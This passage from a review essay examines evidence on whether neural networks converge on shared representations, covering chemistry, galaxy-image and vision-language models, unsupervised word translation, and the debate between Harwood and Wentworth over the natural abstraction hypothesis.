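Their data also bear on the claim that capable models converge. On narrow collections such as flowers or pets, any two models that did well were also similar. On ImageNet, many pairs did well despite low similarity. This may be because a varied collection offers more ways to succeed. A model might recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, but it has fewer ways to tell two kinds of orchid apart. Huh and colleagues expect more varied tasks to narrow the range of possible representations, but on this evidence, more varied pictures can widen it.

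In an appendix, Ciernik and colleagues changed only the training distribution. They trained one version of each of four network designs on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the Places365 versions were more consistent across test collections than those among the ImageNet versions. They suspect that narrow training data allow fewer solutions, so the networks may have converged on a specialised representation of scenes rather than a general one. But four networks make only six pairs, so each correlation used to measure consistency is computed from six points.

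### Molecules and materials

Models in chemistry and materials science are useful here because their training sets differ in well-documented ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, by Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, compared 59 models. Some take atomic positions as input, some take molecules written as strings of letters, some handle proteins, and three are general language models. The paper deliberately varied the test inputs, but the differences in training distribution came only from the choices of the models' developers.

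On materials similar to those most of the atomic models were trained on, such as crystals, the better a model predicted energies, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the best model. Weak models also differed from one another. But training data mattered more than architecture. An eSEN network trained on OMat24, a large materials dataset, was more similar to a network with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to another eSEN network trained on other materials.

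On large molecules unlike anything in most of the training sets, the pattern reversed, and the models grouped by architecture instead of training data. Most of them had nearly the same incomplete information about these molecules, so the similarities within each group may reflect little more than how that architecture handles unfamiliar inputs.

The most interesting case of capable models whose representations don't converge is MACE-OFF, a family of models trained on small molecules. It predicts the energies of small molecules very well, but it represents them differently from the other accurate models, nearly all of which were trained on materials. Its representations also differ from those of MACE-MP, which has almost the same architecture but was trained on materials.

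Edamadaka and colleagues think MACE-OFF is stuck in a local optimum, a solution good enough for its own domain that does not carry over to others. They point out that Orb V3, one of the materials models, does much better on a broader set of molecules. Their interpretation may be right, but most of the materials models learned from one or more of the same three collections, which also makes them more likely to agree with one another. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a universal representation than it first appears.

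According to the paper's summary, models trained on different datasets represent small molecules in very similar ways, but some of its results show less similarity. Its discussion reports that, for the same small molecules, models that shared a training dataset almost always had the same information, while models trained on different datasets often had information that did not overlap. The two statements rest on different measures and models, and the second is more relevant to the effects of dissimilar training data.

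Surprisingly, when the language models were given molecules as strings of letters, they aligned strongly with chemistry models that take the same strings as input, and they aligned with the atomic models about as well as those chemistry models did. The shared input could explain some of the alignment with the chemistry models, because similar-looking strings tend to get similar embeddings in almost any network. The atomic models never receive the strings, so this doesn't explain their alignment with the language models. For these small molecules, however, the string nearly determines the arrangement of the atoms, so both kinds of input contain much the same information.

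Protein sequence models and models of folded protein structure aligned with each other nearly twice as strongly as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. Two of the networks, ESM3 and ProstT5, can take either sequence or structure as input, so part of this alignment may come from comparing a network with itself.

### Galaxies and models trained on everyday pictures

As the large molecules show, high similarity on unfamiliar inputs can mean either that the models found the same structure or that they all missed it. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used test inputs for which one can check which happened. It tested models from ten families on images of galaxies, and nearly all of them had trained on ordinary pictures or on pictures with text. Another model reads spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength.

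Astronomers have independent measurements of these galaxies, so Borrell and colleagues could test what information the embeddings contain. For 45,000 galaxies, they fitted a linear map from each model's embeddings to the galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance), the total mass of its stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass. Predictions were generally more accurate with larger models. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.51 for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope and 0.59 for optical images from a ground-based telescope.

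They then checked whether models that capture more of this physics also agree more. For neighbouring sizes of the same model family, the correlation between physical accuracy and the mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.68 to 0.72. Across families it was lower, at 0.46 and 0.43 for the two kinds of image. CKA showed no significant trend in either comparison. Models that agreed more on unfamiliar galaxies therefore tended to capture more of the physics, the opposite of what happened with unfamiliar molecules.

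In 21 pairs of models, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that predict the three physical properties. Both measures of agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions had no such effect. This is further evidence that the models agree partly because they represent these properties in corresponding ways.

Borrell and colleagues calibrated both CKA and the neighbour score by shuffling, and conclude that models share neighbourhoods but not a global geometry. Each model contributed a single layer, so the main objection to calibrated CKA, that the maximum over layers can mix scores from different layers, doesn't apply here. But CKA depends mostly on the directions of largest variance. If those encode something like image brightness or noise, CKA could miss an agreement about the physics that the neighbour score detects.

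The training distribution also varied, but only across existing models. One family, AstroPT, was trained on galaxy images. It did not predict the physical properties better than the general models, and its similarity scores did not stand out from theirs. This suggests that training on everyday pictures gives galaxies much the same neighbours as training on galaxy images does. However, the evidence comes from one family, whose models differ from the others in training objective as well as data.

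Two other families, PaliGemma and DINOv3, broke the pattern. PaliGemma combines vision with language, but only its language part grows in the larger versions, and the largest captured less of the physics than the smaller ones. DINOv3's smaller models learn to imitate one fixed large model. As they increased in size, their neighbours agreed more with those of the large model and less with those of the other families, although the models captured the physics at least as well. Across all size comparisons, agreement rose with size in only nine of 27 cases for DINOv3, compared with 51 of 69 for the other families.

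Capable models can thus develop less similar representations if their training targets differ. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the remaining tests, so the correlations between physics and agreement apply only to the other families. The DINOv3 models also differ from one another in more than size, so only a controlled training run could show whether imitation causes the divergence.

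## Images, text, sound and video

A vision model receives pixels and a language model receives words, so the two can agree only about what pictures and text both convey. Huh and colleagues found some agreement, with a neighbour score of up to 0.16 on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. Alexei Efros objected that those captions contain much the same information as their pictures. Koepke and colleagues, including Efros, later concluded that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

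### Ten neighbours among 15 million pictures

In their main experiment, Koepke and colleagues used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as queries but enlarged the gallery, the collection that the neighbours come from. One gallery has a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia, and another has 15 million from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. They removed duplicates from both. The vision model is DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and the language model is OpenLLaMA with three billion parameters.

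With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 among 15 million pictures, and with one neighbour it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the score expected by chance. But identical representations would agree in a gallery of any size, so Koepke's group does not accept a large multiple of chance as evidence of convergence. Most matches that remained in the large galleries were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as two crops of one photograph a few pixels apart.

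A larger gallery makes the test finer because it contains closer neighbours. Suppose one picture in a hundred shows a car, and two models both group cars together but arrange them within the group in unrelated ways. In a gallery of 1,100 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours are the ten other cars in both models, so the score is 1. In a gallery of 15 million, there are 150,000 cars, so the two sets of ten neighbours rarely overlap. The expected score falls to about 0.00007, although the models haven't changed.

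If k grows with the gallery, for example as k = n/100, the neighbours in this example are again nearly all the cars, and the score returns to about 1. The real models' scores also stayed stable at every gallery size when k = n/100, which is 150,000 neighbours in the largest gallery. The original result was based on ten neighbours out of 1,024, almost the same proportion, so it measured coarse agreement.

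In a small gallery, the nearest neighbour may also have little to do with the query, and two models may agree on it only because nothing closer is available. When the gallery grew from 1,024 pictures to a million, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. For captions in OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

A finer test is harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also ran it on pairs from the same modality. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 in every gallery, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Models from the same family have an obvious advantage, but scores for DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, also fell much less than those for cross-modal pairs. Across the same range of galleries, scores within one modality fell by at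 most half, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold.

The scores still fell when the researchers reselected the best layers for each gallery, and when they used larger models or models from other families. They then had a Gemini model write new captions of about 500 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. The new captions raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

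Shi and colleagues explain the decline geometrically. Two models disagree about a neighbour when the second one pushes it across the boundary between the k nearest items and the rest. In a larger gallery the boundary lies closer to the query, where a smaller shift is enough to push an item across. They measured the effect on 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and fitted

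$$m_k\propto n^{\beta},$$

with k fixed. The median β was −0.57 for a vision model and a language model, −0.21 for two vision models and −0.01 for two language models that differed only in their random seed. A gallery ten times as large would therefore multiply their scores by about 0.27, 0.62 and 0.98. For unrelated models the factor is 0.1. Shi's team concludes that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. This is compatible with the critique, because the different slopes show that cross-modal agreement extends less far into the details.

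### Stronger language models, video and sound

The hypothesis predicts that agreement grows with capability. In the gallery of 1,024, stronger language models aligned better with DINOv2. With a million pictures, this trend disappeared when alignment was measured over ten neighbours, but returned when it was measured over k = n/100. Better language models thus seem more like vision models in their broad categories, but not in the details.

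Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend predicted the alignment of newer language models. They fitted a line from benchmark score to alignment on 19 models from the original study, then applied it to 36 newer ones. The measure of success was

$$R^2_{\text{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where a is a new model's alignment, â is the line's prediction, and ā is the average alignment of the new models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that predicting the average for every model would have worked better.

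| Benchmark | What it tests | Neighbour score | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| ARC | science questions | −0.58 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | logic | −1.41 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

For the neighbour score, the line still has some predictive value on the two benchmarks closest to ordinary text prediction. On the other four, the newer models' alignment levels off. The CKA column is less informative, because CKA showed only a weak trend among the original models. The line also failed on the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks when the researchers excluded models with further training after pretraining. However, all these comparisons used DINOv2, in four sizes, and a fixed vision model may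 itself limit how far alignment can rise.

A negative value also doesn't rule out a relation between capability and alignment, which may just be flatter than before. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* examined 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between MMLU score and alignment on the Wikipedia captions. On DOCCI, which has careful, detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66 for MMLU and 0.73 for ARC, but it was not significant for GSM8K. Summaries a tenth as long as the DOCCI captions still gave 0.59 for MMLU, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. These results support the trend for coarse agreement, but they don't show whether it holds at a finer scale, because they too are based on ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

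There is less evidence for video and sound. Koepke and colleagues paired one language model, Gemma 2, with a video encoder on 100,000 captioned clips and with an audio encoder on 100,000 captioned recordings. In both cases, agreement fell at fixed k and was stable at k = n/100, as with images. In small galleries, stronger language models aligned slightly better with video and no better with sound. The researchers suspect that the audio captions are too brief to show a trend.

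### When a picture has several captions

In their derivation, Huh and colleagues assume that pictures and captions match one to one. Real data rarely do. About a quarter of the pictures in the Wikipedia collection had more than one caption before duplicates were removed.

Koepke and colleagues tested what happens without the one-to-one pairing, using a dataset with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per photograph.

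The apparent failure here comes from how the neighbour score is calculated. Once a prompt has 12 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of any one of them can all be pictures of the same prompt. The language model has only one embedding for that prompt, so its nearest neighbours have to be other prompts. The two lists then have nothing in common, although both are sensible. On the same embeddings, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as pictures were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 as captions were added, and RSA was similarly steady. A modified neighbour score, which uses a fixed radius around each query and counts all versions of one item together, was also stable.

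Koepke's group therefore treats this drop as a limitation of the test, but treats the drop in larger galleries as a finding about the models. The main reason is that the neighbour score between two vision models did not collapse in larger galleries, as it would have if gallery size alone caused the drop.

### How close models come to the ceiling on ImageNet

Koepke and colleagues studied the overall arrangement using ImageNet photographs from 1,000 labelled classes. A Gemini model wrote captions of up to 500 words, and the researchers compared DINOv2 with 12 language models, correcting the scores by shuffling. They used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling, which in RSA was about 0.95 for two models of the same family and 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

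Vision and language models reached 83–92% of the ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the largest variance, while RSA uses the order of all distances. To find where the models agree, the researchers recomputed both scores using only each model's strongest directions. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was highest with just three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA changed by only 0.01, because those three directions carry 80% of its weight.

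The other directions contain more than noise. Including them lowered RSA by at most 0.02 between two vision models or two language models, so models of the same kind largely share what these directions add. Vision and language models also share more than three directions contain. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement on nearest neighbours among Wikipedia pictures, and that much stronger compression destroyed it.

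The class labels allow a direct comparison of coarse and fine structure. For the average positions of whole classes, cross-modal RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the ceiling of 0.94 set by the least similar pair of vision models. For the order of photographs within a class, it reached 77–85% of the ceiling. Relative to the ceiling, the models therefore agree about as much within classes as between class averages. This fits the idea of shared categories and different details less well than the neighbour scores do.

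The shortfall is largest in the ordering of all photographs. With 15 photographs per class, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class, so this ordering mostly compares individual pictures of different things. A vision model may place a dog on a beach near a boat on a beach, while a language model places it near other dogs. Averaging over a class removes most such effects, and comparing only dogs with dogs avoids many of them.

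### Missing information and different Umwelten

Missing detail in the captions may explain only part of the disagreement between image and text representations. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, cross-modal RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 before levelling off at about 250 words. Language models given the same captions agreed with each other at 0.92 or more, whatever the length.

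Koepke and colleagues interpret this using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term Umwelt, the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Two animals in the same meadow can have different Umwelten because different things matter to them. Similarly, a vision model and a language model might both have information about a scene but organise it differently. Adding more words can supply missing information but can't remove a difference in organisation. Since the benefit of adding words stops early, the researchers conclude that the remaining gap is mostly organisational.

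The conclusion is plausible but not certain. A 500-word caption may be repetitive or omit things that are hard to put into words, such as the exact texture of a wall. Averaging the embeddings over a long caption may also obscure details that the language model encoded. The researchers suggest a stricter test of whether a picture can be reconstructed from a text of under a thousand words. If it can, missing information would no longer be a good explanation for disagreement on such pictures.

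Other work varies the amount of shared information more directly. It splits what two inputs tell us about some target Y into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S.$$

R is the redundant information, which either input provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to the first and second inputs, and S, the synergy, appears only when both are combined. If Y is the place where a photograph was taken, a visible Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" in the caption are redundant. A street sign that the caption doesn't mention is unique to the picture.

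Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, found results in line with the Platonic hypothesis when the two kinds of data were perfectly redundant. As unique information increases, alignment weakens and often stops tracking model performance. Alignment also weakens as the two kinds of data become more heterogeneous, which suggests that it depends on more than the amount of shared information.

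*To Align or Not To Align* reports experiments that forced two encoders to align by adding a penalty of adjustable strength to their training. On artificial data with high redundancy, each encoder's performance rose as the penalty increased, then levelled off. The paper recommends measuring redundancy before deciding how strongly to align two models. A low alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that either model is defective when most of the useful information is unique to one input.

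### Matching pictures and words without pairs

Even coarse agreement can be enough to match pictures with words without paired examples. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested this on whole classes of pictures in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They gave each class one combined embedding, then compared the distances between these embeddings with the distances between the corresponding text embeddings. This often recovered much of the correct matching across four datasets and many models. It also produced a picture classifier that used no captions or labels to connect pictures with words.

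The sets of classes were small, however, and the researchers developed a technique for choosing those likely to match. Their success shows that some sets of concepts are arranged distinctively enough in both kinds of model to be matched, but it is weaker evidence that an arbitrary set could be.

*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) compared four families of language models with three vision architectures. The language models partially converged towards the geometry of the vision models, to a degree that depended on a word's frequency, its number of meanings and how widely its examples are dispersed. Frequency and multiple meanings also affect how well word vectors match.

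Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, went on to match individual pictures and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, starts like Dar's mini-vec2vec by matching cluster centres, but with a better solver. It then looks for a rotation W and a matching T that minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_j T_{ij}\lVert Wx_i-y_j\rVert^2,$$

where x is a picture's embedding, y is a caption's, and T records which ones the method currently pairs. It fixes the rotation to find the best one-to-one matching, then fixes the matching to find the best rotation, and repeats.

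The score is the average share of wrong candidates that lie closer than the right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. On COCO, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of vision and language models, which means about 770 wrong captions out of 5,000 would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, scored 0.0006, or about three wrong captions. When Schnaus and colleagues applied GeoWarP to pairs of text encoders, every pair scored 0.0002 or lower. GeoWarP therefore matches text encoders almost exactly but places a picture only in the same general region as its caption.

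The general region is still useful. GeoWarP classified 47.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly by assigning each one to the nearest class name, compared with 10% for guessing. For one pair of models, six of seven other methods needed between 100 and 500 known pairs to perform as well as GeoWarP did with none, and the seventh never did.

The method also worked when the pictures came from COCO and the captions from a different collection, with an average score of 0.236. Both collections describe everyday photographs, though, so this isn't a severe test of dissimilar data. Most of the loss came from one way of turning a caption into an embedding, which helped with short captions but hurt with long ones. This supports the worry that longer captions may stop helping partly because of how researchers process them.

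CKA predicted success better than the neighbour score did, explaining 73% of the variation on the four captioned collections compared with 40%. This is only weak evidence that a shared global layout matters more than shared neighbourhoods. GeoWarP chooses its first matching of cluster centres by maximising CKA, so CKA would be expected to predict how well it does. Measuring CKA also requires known pairs, so there is not yet a way to tell from unpaired data alone whether a match will work.

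### Whether the hypothesis should predict coarse agreement

Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original hypothesis, also helped supervise the GeoWarP work, which is the closest thing so far to a reply to the critique from one of the hypothesis's authors. Schnaus and colleagues accept that the extent of convergence is unclear and that agreement between modalities is mostly coarse, which they attribute to information specific to each modality. They don't dispute the critique's measurements, but they show that the remaining agreement is enough to connect two models without any known pairs.

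The critique has also become more specific. An early abstract called the evidence for the hypothesis "fragile". The later version says that models share coarse structure, but that there is no evidence they converge to one shared representation, which would require agreement on the details.

The strong form of the hypothesis requires agreement on fine structure as well as coarse, because Huh and colleagues' ideal learners have equal distances at every scale. Current models are not ideal, though, and two imperfect learners converging on the same geometry would agree on coarse structure first. Small errors can change the distance ranking of ten nearly equidistant cars, but they won't put a car among the birds. Coarse agreement today is therefore compatible with full agreement later.

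Two results count against this reading. Two separately trained vision models agree on the details much better than a vision model and a language model do, though random errors should spoil the details in both cases if they were the main problem. And in the gallery of a million pictures, stronger language models did not agree more with vision models on the details, though they should have if models were moving toward full agreement.

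The weaker form of the hypothesis, in which shared information limits agreement, easily fits coarse agreement. Under this form, agreement should rise as captions convey more of the picture, and at first it does. It then levels off early, which is harder to explain unless the extra words added little that the embeddings could express. The results therefore count more against the strong form than the weaker one.

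Agreement between two vision models may also be too high a standard. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, separately trained vision and language models had neighbour scores above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than the score between CLIP's image and text embeddings, even though CLIP is trained to bring each picture and its caption together. Yet CLIP's score in the GeoWarP comparison shows that, on average, it places very few wrong captions ahead of the right one. Two sets of embeddings can therefore match pictures with captions well even when their neighbours differ. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model trained on pairs, had a higher neighbour score than the separate models, so 0.3 is not the limit for pictures and text.

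## What the failures imply for natural-abstraction arguments

Many pairs of languages resist matching, and vision and language models agree better on broad categories than on details. Such results look like evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. For word translation, the argument runs:

1. If some abstractions are natural, the models of both languages will learn them.
2. If both models have learned the same abstractions, their embeddings will have the same geometry.
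3. If the embeddings have the same geometry, unsupervised matching will find the translations.
4. Unsupervised matching does not find the translations.
5. Therefore, abstractions are not natural.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true.

### How much a failed search proves

Each failure is the failure of a particular algorithm. VecMap succeeded on English and Finnish vectors on which the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues had failed. A common geometry doesn't guarantee success, as Hartmann and colleagues showed when they tried to match English vectors from different training algorithms.

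The success rate that Søgaard and colleagues report for Estonian, Finnish and Greek, about one run in ten, allows a rough estimate of how little one failure proves. Suppose this rate holds for every pair that has a usable match, and that runs always fail for pairs without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after n failed runs are

$$\frac{P(\text{no match}\mid n\text{ failures})}{P(\text{match}\mid n\text{ failures})}=\frac{P(\text{no match})}{P(\text{match})}\times\frac{1}{0.9^{\,n}}.$$

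Someone who was 50% confident that no usable match exists would be 53% confident after one failure and 74% confident after ten. If some matches are even harder to find, the failures are weaker evidence that none exists.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the search makes a stronger case against the hypothesis. Even with known translations, Patra and colleagues' maps were less than half as accurate for English and Korean as for English and French. This is direct evidence that the Korean and English vectors fit each other badly, whether the cause is the languages or the texts. The argument then depends on two claims: that both models would have learned any natural abstractions, and that shared abstractions produce a shared geometry.

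### The same concepts at different distances

Two models can have identical concepts but different distances between the things they represent. Suppose both represent animals using two attributes, living in the sea and being a mammal. The first model weights living in the sea at 2 and being a mammal at 1, and the second reverses these weights.

| Animal | First model (sea, mammal) | Second model (sea, mammal) |
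|---|---|---|
| Whale | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Shark | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Lizard | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The whale's nearest neighbour is the shark in the first model and the dog in the second, so no rotation or reflection maps every animal's representation in the first model onto its representation in the second.

Matching these points without labels would give a wrong answer that fits perfectly. Both sets form a rectangle with sides of 1 and 2, so swapping the two coordinates lays one set exactly on the other, but it pairs the shark with the dog. The rectangle's symmetry allows four such fits, and none of them matches more than two animals correctly. If the pairs are known, the solution is easy, because halving the first coordinate and doubling the second turns one model's points into the other's.

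Different weights are realistic because, in the attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues, they depend on the training data. For example, "sea" could have a larger weight for a corpus about fishing than for one about pets. The natural-latents theorem allows for such differences because it guarantees only that each learner's latent can be computed from the other's, and doesn't require distances to match.

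Different weights probably aren't the main problem for Korean, though, because a map that wasn't restricted to rotations barely raised precision. Either the relation between the two spaces is more complicated than a change of weights, or one set of vectors lacks information that the other has.

### Word vectors are weak learners of word forms

Missing information would not be surprising, because the hypothesis concerns capable learners and word-vector models are very limited ones. Skip-gram and fastText train on a few neighbouring words at a time and produce one fixed vector per spelling, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is clearly about a river or a lender. A mismatch between two such models is weak evidence about what better models would learn from the same text.

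Each word vector also corresponds to a spelling rather than a concept. A Finnish model might represent the concept of a house as something shared by the vectors of dozens of word forms. An algorithm that pairs individual vectors cannot capture this.

It is unclear how much of the failure this explains. When Vulić and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, the Basque score did not rise, which suggests that word endings were not the main obstacle.

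Some of the concepts may really differ. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the strong form of the hypothesis "pretty much false" because languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly alike. The commenter mentions the colour blue, and Russian does have separate everyday words for light and dark blue.

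An English speaker can learn the Russian distinction from a few examples, so it is not a counterexample to a hypothesis about what general-purpose systems can learn. Dictionary induction measures which distinctions show up in the word statistics of a particular corpus and does not look for concepts that speakers of another language could never learn.

The failures do refute a stronger assumption, that the word vectors of any two languages are approximately isomorphic. Approximate isomorphism holds quite well for English and Spanish but poorly for English and Korean, at least with the texts and vectors researchers have used.

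### From successful alignment to natural abstractions

If word vectors are too crude for their mismatches to count heavily against the hypothesis, we should be just as cautious about counting their matches in its favour. The argument for the hypothesis also requires that separately trained models align, that they could align only by having the same abstractions, and that they could have the same abstractions only if the world favours them.

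Wentworth is reluctant to draw this conclusion. In the forum thread *E G Blee Goldman's Shortform*, someone asked him whether vec2vec was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Jha and colleagues had reported high similarity across encoders with different architectures, sizes and training datasets. Wentworth replied that the paper technically raises the probability of the hypothesis but is "probably irrelevant". By default, he assumes that researchers who publish empirical machine-learning papers are not measuring what they think they are measuring.

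Blee Goldman then asked whether a test with English and another language would persuade Wentworth more. Dictionary induction had been such a test for years, and its results support both sides. Several of its supposed measurements of geometry turned out to measure a search algorithm or a corpus, so Wentworth's caution is reasonable.

Alignment between two models is doubtful evidence that they share abstractions, because two ideal learners can reproduce the same table of co-occurrences in a world without any discrete concepts. If a rotation maps one encoder's embeddings onto another's, the two encoders arrange texts alike, but neither necessarily divides the world into discrete concepts such as trees, cars and temperatures.

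Shared abstractions are even weaker evidence that the world favours them when people have made the data. For example, a model trained on English and one trained on Finnish will both represent seven days of the week, with Saturday and Sunday a little apart from the rest, and the two sets of representations should match well. The models agree because English and Finnish speakers use the same calendar, not because anything in physics singles out a seven-day cycle. A model trained on text can learn any concept that the writers share, whether or not a learner without human teachers would arrive at it.

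*An Ontology of Representations* makes this case more generally. Current models learn from photographs, text and code, which people produce at a human scale and with human instruments. Their convergence may therefore reflect shared data and learning biases. Models trained on data from other scales or sources might learn different representations.

A commenter on the post objects that shared data can't be the whole explanation, and describes a model that learns which items tend to follow one another. The same kind of co-occurrence signal was useful for both text and gene expression. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, results rose from 0.534 with plain cosine similarity to 0.902, and shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the signal. This suggests that sequences contain usable structure in both domains, but it doesn't show that a learner trained on text and one trained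 on gene expression would share any concepts.

Models of atoms avoid part of the problem, because atomic positions and energies contain no human vocabulary. But chemists chose which structures to include, and many of the models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared were trained on the same datasets.

### Four conditions for convergence

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood attacks the hypothesis more directly. He argues that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar to each other, not because of anything about the world. He also asks which differences between two systems' abstractions would refute the hypothesis, and finds that its defenders could explain away nearly all of them.

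In his first example, two systems with the same goals and freedom to explore observe the same scene. Their cameras differ only in that one records colour and the other black and white. If only the first system develops a concept of blue, defenders will attribute the difference to the camera. Similarly, someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop because they have never encountered one. Convergence thus requires similar senses and environments.

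Convergence also seems to require similar constraints. Harwood imagines a board of 6 × 6 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. After a million steps, the player gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store 72 rules, one for each combination of position and colour. A program that has to be short can use four rules based on "top half" and "bottom half". Both play perfectly, but only the short one uses these abstractions.

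A program's goal also affects which abstractions it uses. If the game rewards white squares around the rim and black squares in the central 4 × 4, Harwood expects a short program to use "rim" and "centre" instead. The two programs would have the same view, environment and length limit, but different abstractions.

With all four conditions added, the hypothesis is that systems converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. Harwood thinks this is close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that systems identical in every respect have the same abstractions.

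English and Finnish word vectors from the same program have the same kind of input, size and training objective, and differ only in their texts. By Harwood's conditions, this should be one of the easier cases for convergence, but the fit was still poor for many language pairs. Changing the training objective, the closest analogue to a goal in word vectors, mattered less than his argument would suggest. Skip-gram and CBOW vectors of English matched almost perfectly when Hartmann and colleagues used known words to fit the rotation. The two objectives are similar, though, so this is only a mild objection to his argument.

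### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied in the comments and agreed with only one of the four conditions, that systems must be in mostly the same environment. Their senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves but still developed concepts of both. Similarly, a capable system with a black-and-white camera could discover colour by looking through tinted filters. Another commenter mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak through her other senses.

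Wentworth rejected the conditions on constraints and goals outright, saying that a failure to converge among systems that differ in both would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. He added that the environment must reward fairly general abilities and that the systems must acquire them. The board game does not qualify, because a program can play it perfectly and be useless for anything else.

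In his view, any environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Highly capable general agents can use nearly all of them, while weaker or narrower agents use a subset. Two weak agents will have more similar subsets if they have similar senses and goals, but he does not expect even weak agents to use abstractions from a continuum between the natural ones.

Incomplete learning could account for many mismatches between word vectors. Suppose two weak learners each acquire half of the available abstractions, independently. Then only half of what the first has learned exists in the second. If each acquires 95%, nearly everything has a counterpart. A matching method that depends on the whole pattern of similarities could fail in the first case and work in the second, even though every abstraction in both models is natural.

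Wentworth argues that capable agents use these abstractions because they are more efficient. A system could in principle simulate a gas particle by particle and never use temperature, but it might need exponentially more computation or training data. If it used an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, its predictions would be wrong. On this view, reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires natural abstractions. The short program with its four rules is a small example of this.

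Another commenter asked what counts as part of nature. If the two players in Harwood's game share a board, the one that cares about the top half also has to learn about the rim to predict the other's moves. Human conventions can become part of an environment in the same way. The metre is arbitrary, and a rerun of history would still produce the concept of distance but probably a different unit. But a system that has to predict people who measure in metres also needs the concept of a metre. Many human concepts may therefore be useful to an AI trained among humans, whether or not a distant alien would share them.

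### Whether the hypothesis is still testable

Harwood was confused that people readily agreed that many systems don't share abstractions but wouldn't count this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. When he asked what would count, one commenter said AI systems failing to converge in how they represent reality. Wentworth's standard is narrower because he requires the systems to have general abilities.

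That standard is testable only if researchers measure a system's ability independently of its concepts. Wentworth says that full generality requires the use of nearly all natural abstractions. If failing to use them were enough to classify a system as narrow, no counterexample could exist. Researchers would have to establish that a system is general from its performance on many different tasks before looking at its concepts. They would also have to identify the natural abstractions in advance, for instance with the mediation and redundancy conditions of the natural-latents theorem, since otherwise defenders could drop from the list any concept that failed to appear.

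Almost none of the mismatches among real models meet this standard. Word vectors are weak, MACE-OFF predicts only the energies of small molecules, and DINOv2 processes only images. The largest language models are general enough to qualify, but they learned from much the same text, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. These experiments therefore haven't refuted the hypothesis, mainly because they didn't test it in Wentworth's sense.

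Discreteness is easier to test, since it should hold for weak learners too. If the set of natural abstractions is discrete, a concept in one model should have either a close counterpart in another or none, and partial matches should be rare. A continuum would produce partial matches of every degree.

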